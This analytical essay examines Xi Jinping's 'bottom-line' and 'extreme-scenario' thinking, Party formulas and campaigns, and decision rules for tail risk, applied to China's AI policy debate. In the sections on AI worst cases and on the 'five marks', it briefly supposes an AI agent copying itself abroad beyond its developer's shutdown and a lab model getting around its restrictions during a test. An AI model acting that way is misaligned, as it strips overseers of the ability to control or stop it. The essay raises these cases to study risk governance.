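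The animal names came later still. Xi told the July 2017 conference that departments had already begun to clean up finance, and People's Daily warned about grey rhinos only afterwards. Guo Shuqing, the chief banking regulator, called property the biggest grey rhino in Chinese finance in November 2020, three months after the red lines. In both cases the label helped explain a decision the leadership had already made.

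In December 2014 Xi argued that spreading the clean-up over a longer period would reduce the shock. He may have been right that a sudden stop would have been worse, and China has avoided a banking panic like the American one of 2008. But waiting reduces the shock only if the problem stops growing, and it kept growing between 2014 and 2017.

### Preventing what nobody can list

Xi words his sentence about the two animals carefully, using a different verb for each. Officials should be "highly vigilant" (高度警惕) about black swans but "guard against" or "prevent" (防范) grey rhinos. This distinction roughly matches what Taleb and Wucker would advise.

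The instructions around the sentence conflict with Taleb's idea of a black swan. In January 2018 Xi introduced it by saying that officials must predict where risks lie before they can prevent them. A year later he used it at a seminar on "preventing and resolving major risks", where he made every official responsible for doing so. Nobody can predict Taleb's black swans, so a danger that an official has written down and planned for is no longer one.

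Xi had put a SARS-like epidemic on his list in 2018, so by his own account COVID-19 was a danger he had foreseen. Taleb also refused to call it a black swan. Yet the 2019 readout does not mention epidemics, and biological security was not among the seven fields. The 2020 volume, compiled after the outbreak, sorts Xi's statements into nine fields, including biological security.

Confusing black swans with grey rhinos also makes it hard to decide whom to blame. An official who ignored a weak dam has a strong incentive to call its collapse a black swan, an event nobody could have foreseen. If his superiors always reject this excuse, they will also punish people for events that really were unforeseeable.

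It is just as hard to know whom to thank when a disaster is prevented. Taleb imagines a legislator who makes airlines lock their cockpit doors just before 11 September 2001. The attacks never happen, so nobody knows what he prevented, and the airlines resent the expense. A Chinese official who spends money on hospital beds that stay empty has the same trouble getting credit.

Still, officials can do a lot to prepare for events they can't foresee. In July 2020 Xi told those fighting floods that it was better to make preparations and not need them than to need them and not have them. Grain stores, spare beds and well-capitalised banks are useful in many different emergencies. In June 2018 he told officials to cut the channels through which trouble in one field spreads to another. Cutting these channels limits the damage whatever caused the trouble. For the same reason, the drive to reduce debt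 gave China some protection against shocks that nobody had predicted, even though it targeted only visible risks.

Monitoring also helps, because people notice an unexpected event sooner. In February 2019 Xi asked financial regulators to track all flows of money, at home and across borders. But the designers of a monitoring system have to choose what it measures, and the first sign of an unprecedented event may be a report from a doctor or bank clerk that fits none of their categories.

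Someone then has to pass that report upward. In 2015 Xi told local officials not to push all responsibility for risks onto their superiors. That makes sense for a familiar risk such as a weak dam, but it could discourage officials from reporting something they don't understand. In February 2020, during the epidemic, he told them to watch for dangers outside their own fields as well and to report their views to superiors immediately. That instruction is right for a black swan, but officials will follow it only if they expect their superiors to welcome bad news.

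## Fixed formulas and campaign-style mobilization

An official can respond to a warning from Xi by repeating it, without finding any danger. Party members show loyalty by repeating approved fixed formulas, or *tifa* (提法), word for word. They call this practice *biaotai* (表态), or declaring one's position.

In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Howard Wang of RAND, a US research organisation, describes what these formulas have in common. Officials repeat them exactly, can trace them to a leader or leading body, and find them in Party documents. Many also combine two aims that are in tension. "Bottom-line thinking" fits this description well because it comes from Xi, officials study it in his collected statements, and its definition pairs the worst outcome with the best.

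### Who sets the words

Leaders and their advisers argue over wording in internal documents. Once they agree, Party media publish the formula and explain it. Wang writes that in 1986, a group that had agreed on its plans for political reform spent two days debating what to call them. It chose "building a socialist democracy", and the phrase went into the report to the next Party Congress. A formula can also start below the leadership. Air force theorists were already writing about a "world-class air force" when Xi announced in 2016 that he wanted a "world-class military". Wang thinks Xi's phrase very likely came from theirs.

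Michael Schoenhals, a Swedish scholar of Chinese politics, argued in *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992) that control over wording is itself a form of power. He studied the circulars that tell officials and editors which terms to use, and concluded that they shaped political language more than ideology did. He describes how Hu Qiaomu, a Party ghost-writer, went over the People's Daily each morning in 1955 while a junior editor took notes. Schoenhals also found a saying among bureaucrats, which Robert Barnett repeats in an essay in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, that if a formulation is off by a millimetre, the theory will be wrong by a thousand kilometres.

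The Party defends this precision by claiming that its formulas are scientific and that changing the wording would therefore change the finding. The precision is also practical, because a leader in Beijing can easily check whether millions of officials use the right words but cannot check what they believe.

Ambitious officials sometimes use a formula before the Party formally adopts it. In January 2016, several provincial leaders pledged to safeguard Xi as the "core" of the Party, according to The China Story's *The Language of Discipline*. The Central Committee did not formally adopt the term until October.

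### Changed words and repeated words

Because officials copy formulas so closely, a changed word is usually deliberate. In 2013 the Party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive". Party media explained that the new word ruled out excessive interference by the state. Yet many of the reforms announced that year later stalled, so even a changed word shows only what the leaders agreed to say they would pursue.

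Shortening a formula can matter as much as introducing a new one. Qian Gang, a veteran journalist, founded the China Media Project, the research group that translated the list of Xi's popular expressions. His *China Discourse Report 2018* (Qian, 2018) treated the shortening of "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" to "Xi Jinping Thought" as the most important thing to watch that year. The shorter phrase would match "Mao Zedong Thought" and bring Xi closer to Mao's rank.

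Qian also measures repetition. His report, which Hong Kong Free Press (2019) also published, sorts phrases by how intensely the People's Daily uses them, and the hottest are "blazing". China Media Project's *CMP Discourse Tracker #02* (2024) uses a six-tier scale and found that "comprehensively deepening reform" jumped from 79 articles to 272 in July 2024, the month of the Third Plenum. The jump is clear evidence of what the propaganda system was promoting, but not that much reform followed, and foreign reporters noticed few concrete policies. According to China Media Project's *CMP Discourse Tracker #01* (2024), some China specialists dismissed the group's early work as reading tea leaves.

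Counting words within a single speech is less useful. "Security" appears 91 times in Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress, up from 54 in 2017, and many foreign analysts treated the increase as significant. Wang points out that repetition in one document does not make a phrase a formula. In 2012 Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, warned officials against the same kind of counting because they might neglect subjects that came up less often. MCLC List's *party watchwords* compares Party Congress reports over thirty years and finds that the use of "democracy" hardly changed, but a steady count is also little evidence of how much say Chinese citizens had.

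Wang's best evidence concerns the pairing of development and security. In 2014 Xi tried out several phrases that gave the two equal weight, although "development first" had been the Party's formula since 2002. Chinese newspapers used "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全) once in 2014, not at all in the next two years, and about 50 times a year from 2017 to 2019. In 2020 the Central Committee put the phrase into its proposals for the next five-year plan. Newspapers used it 655 times that year and 1,594 times in 2021.

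Wang infers that other leaders quietly resisted Xi for six years. He may be right, though some of the delay probably came from waiting for the next five-year plan. He also admits that an analyst in 2014 could not have known that Xi was failing to get his way, which became clear only after Xi had prevailed.

For *Reading China* (2018), Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong trained a statistical model on past issues of the People's Daily to recognise which articles the editors put on the front page, then tested it on newer issues. If the model suddenly did worse, the editors' priorities had probably changed. They report that an index based on these drops in performance predicted major policy changes, including the market reforms of 1978. This is fairly good evidence that the newspaper's priorities help predict policy. But the researchers already knew when those changes had happened, and their model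 tracks which subjects matter to the editors, not whether officials carry out a formula. The index would also barely respond to a phrase that the newspaper has repeated for years.

### How a campaign runs

Repeating a formula is often the first step in a campaign, a concentrated drive in which one central priority temporarily overrides routine procedure. The Stanford sociologist Xueguang Zhou (2022), in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance*, sees such drives as a response to the problems of ruling a huge country through a long chain of command. Orders weaken as they pass down the chain, and a campaign is a way to force them through. Zhou based his account of Chinese government on fieldwork that he began in 2004 in a rural township in northern China, according to Stanford APARC's *Stanford Sociologist Unveils How China Is Governed*.

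Mao's campaigns followed a fairly regular course. The Party tried out competing proposals, summed up the task in a slogan and chose model sites where officials could train. For the most important drives, it also sent in "work teams" from outside to push local officials along. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told the Party to stop launching campaigns. Perry argues in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns* that Deng's successors kept many of the methods but avoided the word "campaign".

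Her main example is the drive to build a "New Socialist Countryside", which the Central Committee announced in October 2005. It promised villages better roads, free schooling and medical cooperatives, and its slogan summed up its aims in twenty characters. Between April 2006 and January 2007, every county Party secretary and county head in China, more than 5,300 people, had to attend a week of training. The city of Xuzhou alone sent 3,078 work teams to its villages.

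Then officials and villagers had to show enthusiasm. One county near the old revolutionary base of Yan'an held speech competitions on "the party in my heart" and mass meetings to praise the most enthusiastic villagers. Local leaders also needed successes to show their superiors, so some chose villages that were already well off as models. Officials in poor areas were especially likely to submit false reports.

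Demands tend to grow as they pass down the levels of government, a pattern known in Chinese as 层层加码 ("adding weight at every level"). If Beijing wants 100 inspections and each of four lower levels raises the target by a tenth, the last level has to carry out 146. Officials at each level want a margin in case those below fall short, and those competing for promotion want to look keener than their peers. While the campaign lasts, it is usually safer for officials to ask for too much than too little, as China's pandemic enforcement showed again.

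In Wen county, Henan, leaders who wanted more beautiful villages ordered thousands of officials, teachers and medical workers to pull up crops in front of houses and along roads. They threatened to cut the welfare payments of poor villagers who objected. Ganzhou, a city in Jiangxi, started with peasant councils and moderate changes, but *China's Campaign to Build a New Socialist Countryside* (2015) found that the city's programme also turned into a top-down demolition campaign.

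Eventually the leadership turns to other matters. Li Lifeng (2014), a political scientist at Nanjing University, argues that the gains from mass campaigns are hard to make routine, so the Party has to keep launching new ones. Xi saw this problem himself in November 2014, when officials took extreme measures to clear Beijing's air for a summit of Pacific leaders. In a remark translated by the China Media Project, he noted that some people called the result "APEC blue", beautiful but soon gone, and said he hoped it would last.

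### Bottom-line thinking after an explosion

In the summer of 2020, a deadly flash explosion struck a chemical factory in Xiantao, a small city in Hubei province. The city's Party secretary, Zhou Zhihong, responded by calling for stronger bottom-line thinking, according to China Policy. Zhou also wanted rigorous hygiene, a better grasp of safety requirements and a "harder style" of enforcement.

Xi had used the phrase for financial crises and threats to national rejuvenation, but it can reasonably be applied to a factory, since an explosion is a worst case that managers can plan for. Still, any competent official would have asked for stricter safety measures after a fatal accident, even if Xi had never used the phrase.

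The phrase may also have shown the secretary's superiors that Xiantao was following the central line, when China had just begun a three-year national drive on workplace safety. It could have given inspectors some political backing if a factory owner resisted them. The speech alone cannot show which effect mattered more, or whether any factory in Xiantao became safer.

### Why officials repeat the phrase and keep quiet about the danger

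During Zhou's fieldwork, a local official told him that a report to superiors is good only if it mentions the tasks they have assigned, however much work it describes. Repeating the current formula therefore protects an official even if he does little else. Reporting a new danger is much riskier, because his superiors then have to pay for a remedy or share the blame for ignoring the warning.

This matters most for rare disasters. An official might think a chemical plant has a 1% chance of exploding in any year and expect to move to another post in three years. The chance of an explosion before he leaves is then about 3%. Over thirty years, under a series of officials who reason the same way, it is about 26%. If he closes the plant, his area loses jobs and tax revenue immediately. If he says nothing, he will probably leave before an explosion happens, and if it happens sooner, he can show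 that he held the study sessions.

Study sessions may not save an official's job after a bad accident. Chinese officials do get dismissed over such accidents, which gives them a good reason to inspect chemical plants. But the threat of dismissal works best for dangers that everyone recognises, where investigators can easily establish who ignored the rules. It is much less effective for unfamiliar dangers that no superior has asked about.

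Pressure from above can also produce false alarms. Zhou begins his history of campaigns with the sorcery scare of 1768, the subject of Philip Kuhn's book *Soulstealers*. Rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls by cutting off the ends of their braids. The Qianlong emperor suspected a plot against his dynasty, which required men to wear the braid, and accused provincial governors of hiding the truth. The governors then found many suspects, some of whom confessed under torture. When senior ministers in Beijing re-examined the cases, they found the confessions unreliable.

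The governors first told the emperor too little and then told him what he expected to hear. A modern campaign against risk can go wrong in the same way, with officials sending many reports about the dangers on the leader's list and few about anything else. The China Media Project argues that governing by campaign also depends on controlling information, because the leadership has to direct the story. That control makes it harder for journalists to report what officials leave out.

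### Signalling power without persuading

The political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015) argues that propaganda can show how strong a government is even when nobody finds it convincing, which would explain why the Party spends so much effort on formulas that many people repeat without believing. His example is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state television news, which has stayed stiff and formal despite many calls to modernise it. Producing propaganda on this scale is expensive, and a weak government could not do it, so viewers can conclude that the state is powerful even if they ignore everything the newsreader says.

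Huang tested the idea on Chinese college students, who have to take courses in ideology and politics. Students with more exposure to this teaching were more likely to think the government was good at keeping control and less willing to take part in dissent, but they were not more satisfied with China's system of government. The survey alone cannot prove that the teaching caused these views, because students who paid more attention in class may have differed in other ways.

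*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause. Huang showed people crude messages from a real Chinese campaign. The messages lowered their opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest. Huang concludes that such propaganda helps a government in the short run and may damage it later. He measured what people said they would do, which is easier to change than what they do in a real crisis.

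Propaganda can also persuade people to support a government in normal times, according to extensive research cited by Yang and Zhu (2025) in *Twisted tongue*. Official language can affect even people it neither persuades nor impresses. Hillman and Ji (2025), in *Language, Discourse, and Hegemony*, argue that compulsory phrases under Mao silenced dissent even when they failed to create believers, because everyone had to say correct things in the correct words.

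Huang studied citizens, while Xi directs most of his language about risk at officials. If the same logic applies to them, township officials who copy Xi's sentence about black swans and grey rhinos show Beijing that its orders reach the lowest level of government, and show other officials that everyone is complying, but they don't tell either audience whether the local dam is safe.

### Is a formula empty?

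Many formulas lose most of their meaning. The Diplomat (2013) reported that the media applied Xi's "Chinese Dream" to almost everything that year, including the basketball player Yao Ming's achievements and a popular science website. Party leaders also complain about empty repetition. A senior People's Daily editor urged officials in 2018 to oppose "false loyalty", and Xi has said that study must not stop at memorising concepts and formulas.

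A formulaic phrase can still have substance. Every important policy in China gets a formula, including those with large budgets and real penalties. The National Security Law of 2015 made Xi's Comprehensive National Security Concept binding on security work. The New Socialist Countryside program paid for village roads, though it also left some villages with heavy debts. Schoenhals argues in *Abandoned or Merely Lost in Translation?* that careful management of political language in the 1980s and 1990s helped China avoid a sudden collapse like the Soviet Union's.

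Campaigns can also succeed where routine government fails. Feng's *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* reviews Chinese research on this question. Local officials had little reason to enforce pollution rules when their superiors judged them on growth, and a campaign could change that for a while. The change lasted in Beijing, where the concentration of fine particles in the air fell by about two-thirds between 2013 and 2024, so the clear skies known as "APEC blue" were less fleeting than people had feared.

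Repetition is therefore poor evidence either way. Money, staff and new laws are much better evidence that a formula has consequences, but they don't show that anyone has thought carefully about the danger. The officials in Wen county, for example, took their slogan seriously and pulled up poor people's food crops to carry it out.

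## What tail-risk reasoning is and how to recognize it

Tail-risk reasoning means basing decisions partly on losses that are unlikely but would be very large or irreversible. The name comes from graphs of possible outcomes, where the rare extremes form a thin tail. A family that insures its house against fire reasons this way. The house will probably never burn down, but the family pays every year because it could not afford to lose the house.

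Tail-risk reasoning is for losses that could spread widely or that nobody could undo. Most risks don't need it. *Risky Business*, an essay from the London School of Economics, uses the example of crossing a road. The worst outcome is getting run over by a car, which is very bad but has an upper limit and does not spread to everyone else.

It also matters whether anyone knows the odds. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein suggests in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that AI may be a case of uncertainty. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among these figures.

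### Four decision rules

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in 1738, the Swiss mathematician Bernoulli (1954) argued that this rule was a poor guide for someone with little to fall back on. For example, a poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, even though its expected value is 10,000.

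Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between an option that leads to either getting $100 or being shot and one that leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose the second, however unlikely they were to be shot under the first.

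John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made sense only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway, and risk an outcome they could hardly accept if they choose differently.

The safety-first rule comes from finance. In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), A. D. Roy proposed that investors choose the portfolio least likely to end in disaster. *Comment* (2009), a short note on the rule, describes its aim as economic survival. In a common variant, investors seek the best return that keeps the chance of disaster within a set limit.

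The precautionary principle was developed for environmental policy and has many versions. Principle 15 of the *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* says that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A 1998 conference at Wingspread, in the United States, went further and called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established the causes.

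The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle specifies a harm, how much people must know about its causes, and a remedy. Turner and Hartzell (2004) use his analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* to show how much the wording matters. The Rio Declaration's version rules out only one excuse for inaction, so a government could do nothing and still comply if it gave a different reason.

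### One safeguard, two possible losses

Suppose a safeguard costs 20 a year and eliminates a danger that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. If the loss would be 100,000, the expected loss is 100 a year, five times the safeguard's cost. If the loss would be only 10,000, the expected loss is 10 a year, half the safeguard's cost.

To illustrate safety-first, suppose also that any loss above 50,000 would ruin the owner, who will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin each year. To illustrate the precautionary principle, suppose that the loss is serious damage to health or the environment and that scientists still disagree about its causes.

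| Rule | Loss of 100,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Buy: 20 prevents an average loss of 100 | Don't buy: 20 prevents an average loss of 10 |
| Maximin | Buy: the worst outcome is 20, not 100,000 | Buy: the worst outcome is 20, not 10,000 |
| Safety-first | Buy: the chance of ruin is ten times the limit | No need to buy: the loss would not be ruinous |
| Precautionary principle, Rio wording | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to delay: the measure is cost-effective | No objection to delay: the measure is not cost-effective |
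| Precautionary principle, Wingspread wording | Take precautions | Take precautions |

With the larger loss, every rule favours buying the safeguard, even though the owner gets nothing for the money in 999 years out of 1,000. Someone who planned only for the most likely year would never buy it. Ordinary expected value is enough for tail-risk reasoning when the loss is big and the odds are known, so no special rule or gloomy temperament is required.

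Rough odds are sometimes enough too. If experts could say only that the chance was between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 400, the expected loss in the larger case would be between 25 and 250 a year, and the safeguard would be worth buying anywhere in that range. In the smaller case, the expected loss would be between 2.5 and 25 a year, and the owner would need better evidence to decide. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even calculation when regulators know the range but not the exact probability.

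Maximin leads to strange choices when the odds are known. The owner would have to pay 9,999 every year to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000. Economists have long objected that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would accept this. Sunstein replies that the objection fails under true uncertainty, where nobody can say that the danger is remote. But in an earlier article, *Maximin*, he concluded that regulators who followed the rule would generally make people worse off. A society facing twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything it had on preventing one of them, leaving nothing for a lesser but still terrible danger with a 90% chance of happening.

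### Which rule bottom-line thinking resembles

Xi tells officials to prepare for the worst while working for the best result. Maximin resembles only the first half of this advice, because it ignores the best result. Safety-first is closer, especially when Xi uses "bottom line" to mean a limit that nobody may cross, because officials can pursue growth as long as they stay above it. In experiments that Sunstein cites, most participants took a similar approach and wanted to distribute goods to get the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum.

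Officials applying safety-first, however, need to know what counts as a disaster and what probability of one they may accept. Xi's definition gives no probabilities and does not say how much to spend. When he does set a limit, as with "no systemic risk" in finance, it is zero, which makes safety-first as demanding as maximin.

Leaving out probabilities is not a serious fault if nobody knows them. Sunstein argues that regulators can still ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by avoiding it. In his example, the outcomes of one option range from −5 to 10, and those of another from −6 to 15. Choosing the first makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial. In his definition, Xi tells officials to look at the worst case, but he doesn't tell them to ask what they would give up to avoid it.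 He came closer to that question in 2016, when he warned against pursuing absolute security at any cost.

Critics call the precautionary principle "either vacuous or irrational", an objection that Steel sets out to answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Bottom-line thinking has the same problem. If it means only that officials should consider what might go wrong, hardly anyone would disagree. If it means preventing the worst no matter what must be given up, no government could follow it. Turner and Hartzell suspect that the precautionary principle is plausible only because it is vague. They say vagueness is a weakness in a rule for making decisions, but allow that it may be useful if people treat the principle as a "banner" for a shared commitment. Officials use Xi's phrase in this second way when they copy it into work reports.

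### When there are two worst cases

Worst-case thinking has a deeper problem when every choice could end in catastrophe. Manson compares this problem to an objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because eternal punishment is possible. The objection is that God might instead punish people who believe only to be safe. Similarly, a precaution might itself lead to disaster.

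Regulators often face milder versions of this. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein discusses arsenic in American drinking water, which might kill more than 100 people a year in the worst case. But a stricter standard could make public water more expensive and drive some people to private wells with even more arsenic. He concludes that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including inaction.

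Chinese leaders have heard about two worst cases for AI, one that is a reason to speed up and one that is a reason for more caution, even if it slows development. Around March 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reportedly warned Premier Li Qiang that China was far behind the United States and lacked self-sufficiency, according to GZERO Media's *China worries about falling behind on AI*. In June 2026, Li told a conference in Dalian that the world risked "losing control" of frontier technology if regulation was too slow, according to ARY News' *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026).

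Both concerns are common in Chinese public debate. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should come first in work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China was promoting AI as an engine of growth while talking more concretely about catastrophic risks. Xi also combined the two concerns at the White House on 24 September 2026. He called for AI to remain "always under human control" and described US-China competition as a "race of catching up with one another", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*.

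"Prepare for the worst" doesn't determine whether China should race ahead on AI or slow down, because its leaders must first decide which outcome is worse. Suppose they rate losing control of AI at −100 and permanent American dominance at −60, and that racing ahead risks only the loss of control while slowing down risks only American dominance. Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, they would slow down. If they swapped the two ratings, they would race ahead.

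Slowing down might not remove the danger, because an American system could escape human control and harm China too. Both policies would then have the same worst outcome, −100, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either. To choose, the leaders would have to ask how much a Chinese slowdown reduces the chance of losing control, which is the kind of question that bottom-line thinking leaves out.

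Some precautions avoid the conflict. Testing a powerful model before release, or making sure engineers can shut it down, might set China back only a few weeks in the race. Rawls's condition of caring little about the lost gains is then nearly met, and worst-case reasoning works well. It is much less helpful when the proposed precaution is to stop building more capable models for several years.

A defender of Xi's doctrine could reply that it does supply the missing choice, because it ranks security interests and treats political security as the foundation. Turner and Hartzell consider a similar solution, in which decision makers settle which goal matters more when protecting human health would damage the environment.

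This reply works when only one of the dangers threatens the top interest. If an AI product might cause unrest and a ban would cost some companies money, officials can use the ranking to decide. But falling behind the United States and losing control of AI could each threaten the Party's rule. Officials can put political security first and still not know which of the two is more likely to destroy it, or which policy would protect it better.

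The lack of an agreed answer also leaves room for self-interest. Writing for Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, Dong Ting argues that nobody can convince everyone that the greatest AI risk is mass unemployment, a superintelligent takeover or something else, so governments emphasise the dangers that suit their own strategies. Her examples are the United States, Europe and China, but ministries within one government can do the same. They will tend to stress the risk of falling behind if they fund AI, and loss of control if they police it.

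### The five marks

Since the wording leaves so much open, an outsider has to look at what officials do with it. Five signs would suggest real tail-risk reasoning: officials name a scenario, accept sacrifices, pass bad news upward, revise plans in response to evidence, and act before the harm is irreversible. These signs follow from Manson's three parts, which require planners to describe the harm, learn about its causes, and give something up for a remedy. Because the harm may be permanent, planners must also act in time.

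A named scenario describes what could happen and how, in enough detail for someone to prepare. An example is "an AI agent copies itself to computers abroad and its developer cannot shut it down". A routine formula would be a general phrase such as "related risks", the wording in the January 2026 readout.

Accepting a cost means giving up something valuable now, such as money, growth or a product launch. The owner in the example could pay for the safeguard for a hundred years, and there would still be a 90% chance that the loss would never have happened even without it. A routine formula would lead to study sessions and posters, which cost little. Turner and Hartzell note that people sometimes take precautions they know are useless, mainly for the benefit of onlookers. The cost should also relate to the danger, since a campaign like Wen county's can be expensive without protecting anyone.

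Officials who take a rare danger seriously want to hear about near misses, because the disaster itself happens too seldom to learn from. If a laboratory's model gets around its restrictions during a test, the report should reach someone who can stop the work, and the sender should not suffer for sending it. If worst-case language were only a routine formula, superiors would mostly receive reports that their subordinates had studied the leader's speech and achieved good results.

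A government that reasons about risk should also change its plans in response to evidence, dropping precautions that prove unnecessary and strengthening ones that fail. Sunstein points out that philosophers once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as model cases for maximin, and that both examples now look badly out of date. If a government is only repeating a routine formula, its policy would change when the leadership's priorities changed, whatever the evidence showed.

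Timing is the hardest requirement to meet, because waiting often brings better information. Sunstein accepts that delay can turn uncertainty into measurable risk, but waiting is a mistake if the harm could become permanent in the meantime. Officials who reason about tail risks would therefore impose some restrictions before the first disaster, while those repeating a routine formula would more often crack down afterwards. The Party secretary of Xiantao, for example, called for stronger bottom-line thinking after the factory had exploded.

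Some signs of tail-risk reasoning are easier to fake than others. A ministry can quickly write a frightening scenario, but it usually won't delay a profitable technology just to appear cautious.

### What the test can miss

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the marks of tail-risk reasoning are absent or hidden. China may have detailed plans for an AI emergency that no foreigner has seen, and Xi's January 2026 warning about loss of control stayed out of the public text for four months. Warnings passed upward are especially hard to observe, because outsiders tend to learn about them only after a disaster, when investigators ask who knew. Laws, budgets and delayed products are easier to see. Finding a mark is therefore much stronger evidence than failing to find one.

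A government can also show several marks of tail-risk reasoning and still reason badly. *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World*, a newsletter essay, describes a November 2001 briefing in which the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists might have met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney concluded that the United States should treat even a 1% chance of such a threat as a certainty in its response. He had a specific scenario and wanted to act early, but treating 1% as 100% makes a safeguard look a hundred times more valuable than it is. A government can do that for only a few dangers before it runs out of money and soldiers.

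Democratic governments also fail the test. President Donald Trump had dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Before his September 2026 summit with Xi, he wrote that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Afterwards he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead of China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Trump treats losing the lead as the worst case and gives little weight to losing control. If China falls short on one of the marks, the cause may be the race between the two countries rather than anything peculiar to Xi's doctrine or one-party rule.

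## Extreme scenarios: preparing the economy for sanctions and conflict

Extreme-scenario thinking (极限思维, literally "limit thinking") goes further than bottom-line thinking. An official using bottom-line thinking would try to keep oil imports flowing and have a plan in case they stopped, while one using extreme-scenario thinking would assume they had already stopped and work out how long the country's lorries and tractors could keep running.

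Meng defines the newer term in *The Value and Significance of Bottom-Line Thinking*, written for a Chinese website on Marxist research. The term borrows the word "limit" from mathematics, and the method is to push a serious problem to its extreme and reason from there. Meng tells officials to stop hoping that an opponent will be kind or make a mistake, and to mobilize everything they have for a counterattack. Xi's definition of bottom-line thinking gives as much weight to working for the best result as to preparing for the worst.

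Meng applies the idea to foreign pressure, natural disasters and social conflict, but not to AI. Meng recommends preparing for disasters with "redundancy", such as building flood defences to a higher standard than usual. Xi took a similar view when he ran Zhejiang, saying it was better for nine precautions out of ten to prove unnecessary than to be caught unprepared once, according to the newspaper feature on Typhoon Bavi.

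### The meeting of 30 May 2023

Extreme-scenario thinking became prominent on 30 May 2023, when Xi chaired the first meeting of the newly appointed Central National Security Commission. In the State Council's official English readout, the commission urged preparation for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" and for "high winds, choppy waters, and even dangerous storms".

Xi had already used the image of storms in his report to the Party Congress in October 2022, but there he paired it only with bottom-line thinking. The commission added extreme-scenario thinking seven months later, probably to sound more alarmed. The leadership had reason to be alarmed, since in 2022 Western governments had frozen about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves and the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

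AI appears in Xinhua's Chinese readout two paragraphs after the reference to storms, in a list of tasks. The commission asks officials to protect political security, improve the security governance of networks, data and AI, and speed up work on an early-warning system for national security. It also calls for more work on security law and education. The commission approved guidelines on early warning and on education at the same meeting.

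The readout makes AI a matter of national security but doesn't describe it as a source of extreme scenarios. The link could be indirect, because the instruction to prepare for extremes can reasonably be read as covering everyone who works on national security, including those who deal with AI. Even on that reading, the readout doesn't describe what an AI disaster would look like or show whether the commission had one in mind.

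Foreign reports connected AI and extreme scenarios much more closely. The Associated Press's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) opened with AI and quoted the passage on extreme scenarios a little further down. The Los Angeles Times ran the same story under the headline *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI*. The story also quoted the Beijing Youth Daily on the need to assess AI's risks and keep it controllable, wording that is not in Xinhua's readout.

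The timing helps explain the emphasis. Leading AI researchers and executives published a statement about the risk of human extinction on the same day, and the Associated Press reported the two events together. Readers could easily have concluded that Xi was responding to the same fear.

Xi's later use of the phrase does not support that conclusion. In his April 2026 speech on natural disasters, which *Qiushi* published in full in August, Xi (2026) asks officials to use extreme-scenario thinking to work out where a catastrophe might strike, how to prevent it and how to carry out a rescue. He mentions AI only as a tool for disaster work, along with satellites and drones.

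### An economy that can run on its own

A week after the 2023 meeting, Xi visited manufacturers in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, and applied the phrase to the economy. Zheng reports in *Dual circulation needed to protect China economy in ‘extreme’ circumstances* that Xi said China was building up its domestic economy so that it could keep operating normally "under extreme circumstances". Xi added that this did not conflict with foreign trade.

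The policy behind this remark, "dual circulation", makes the home market the economy's mainstay while keeping China open to trade. Xi had explained the reasoning in 2020, during the pandemic. China had grown by importing raw materials and selling finished goods abroad, but other countries were turning inward. He said a large economy had the advantage of being able to produce and sell within its own borders, and China had 1.4 billion consumers.

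In the extracts that the Center for Strategic Translation discusses, the Party's 2022 security manual also promises stability under "extreme circumstance" without defining the term. It identifies an "Achilles' heel", the points in supply chains where a foreign power could cut off technology that Chinese companies need.

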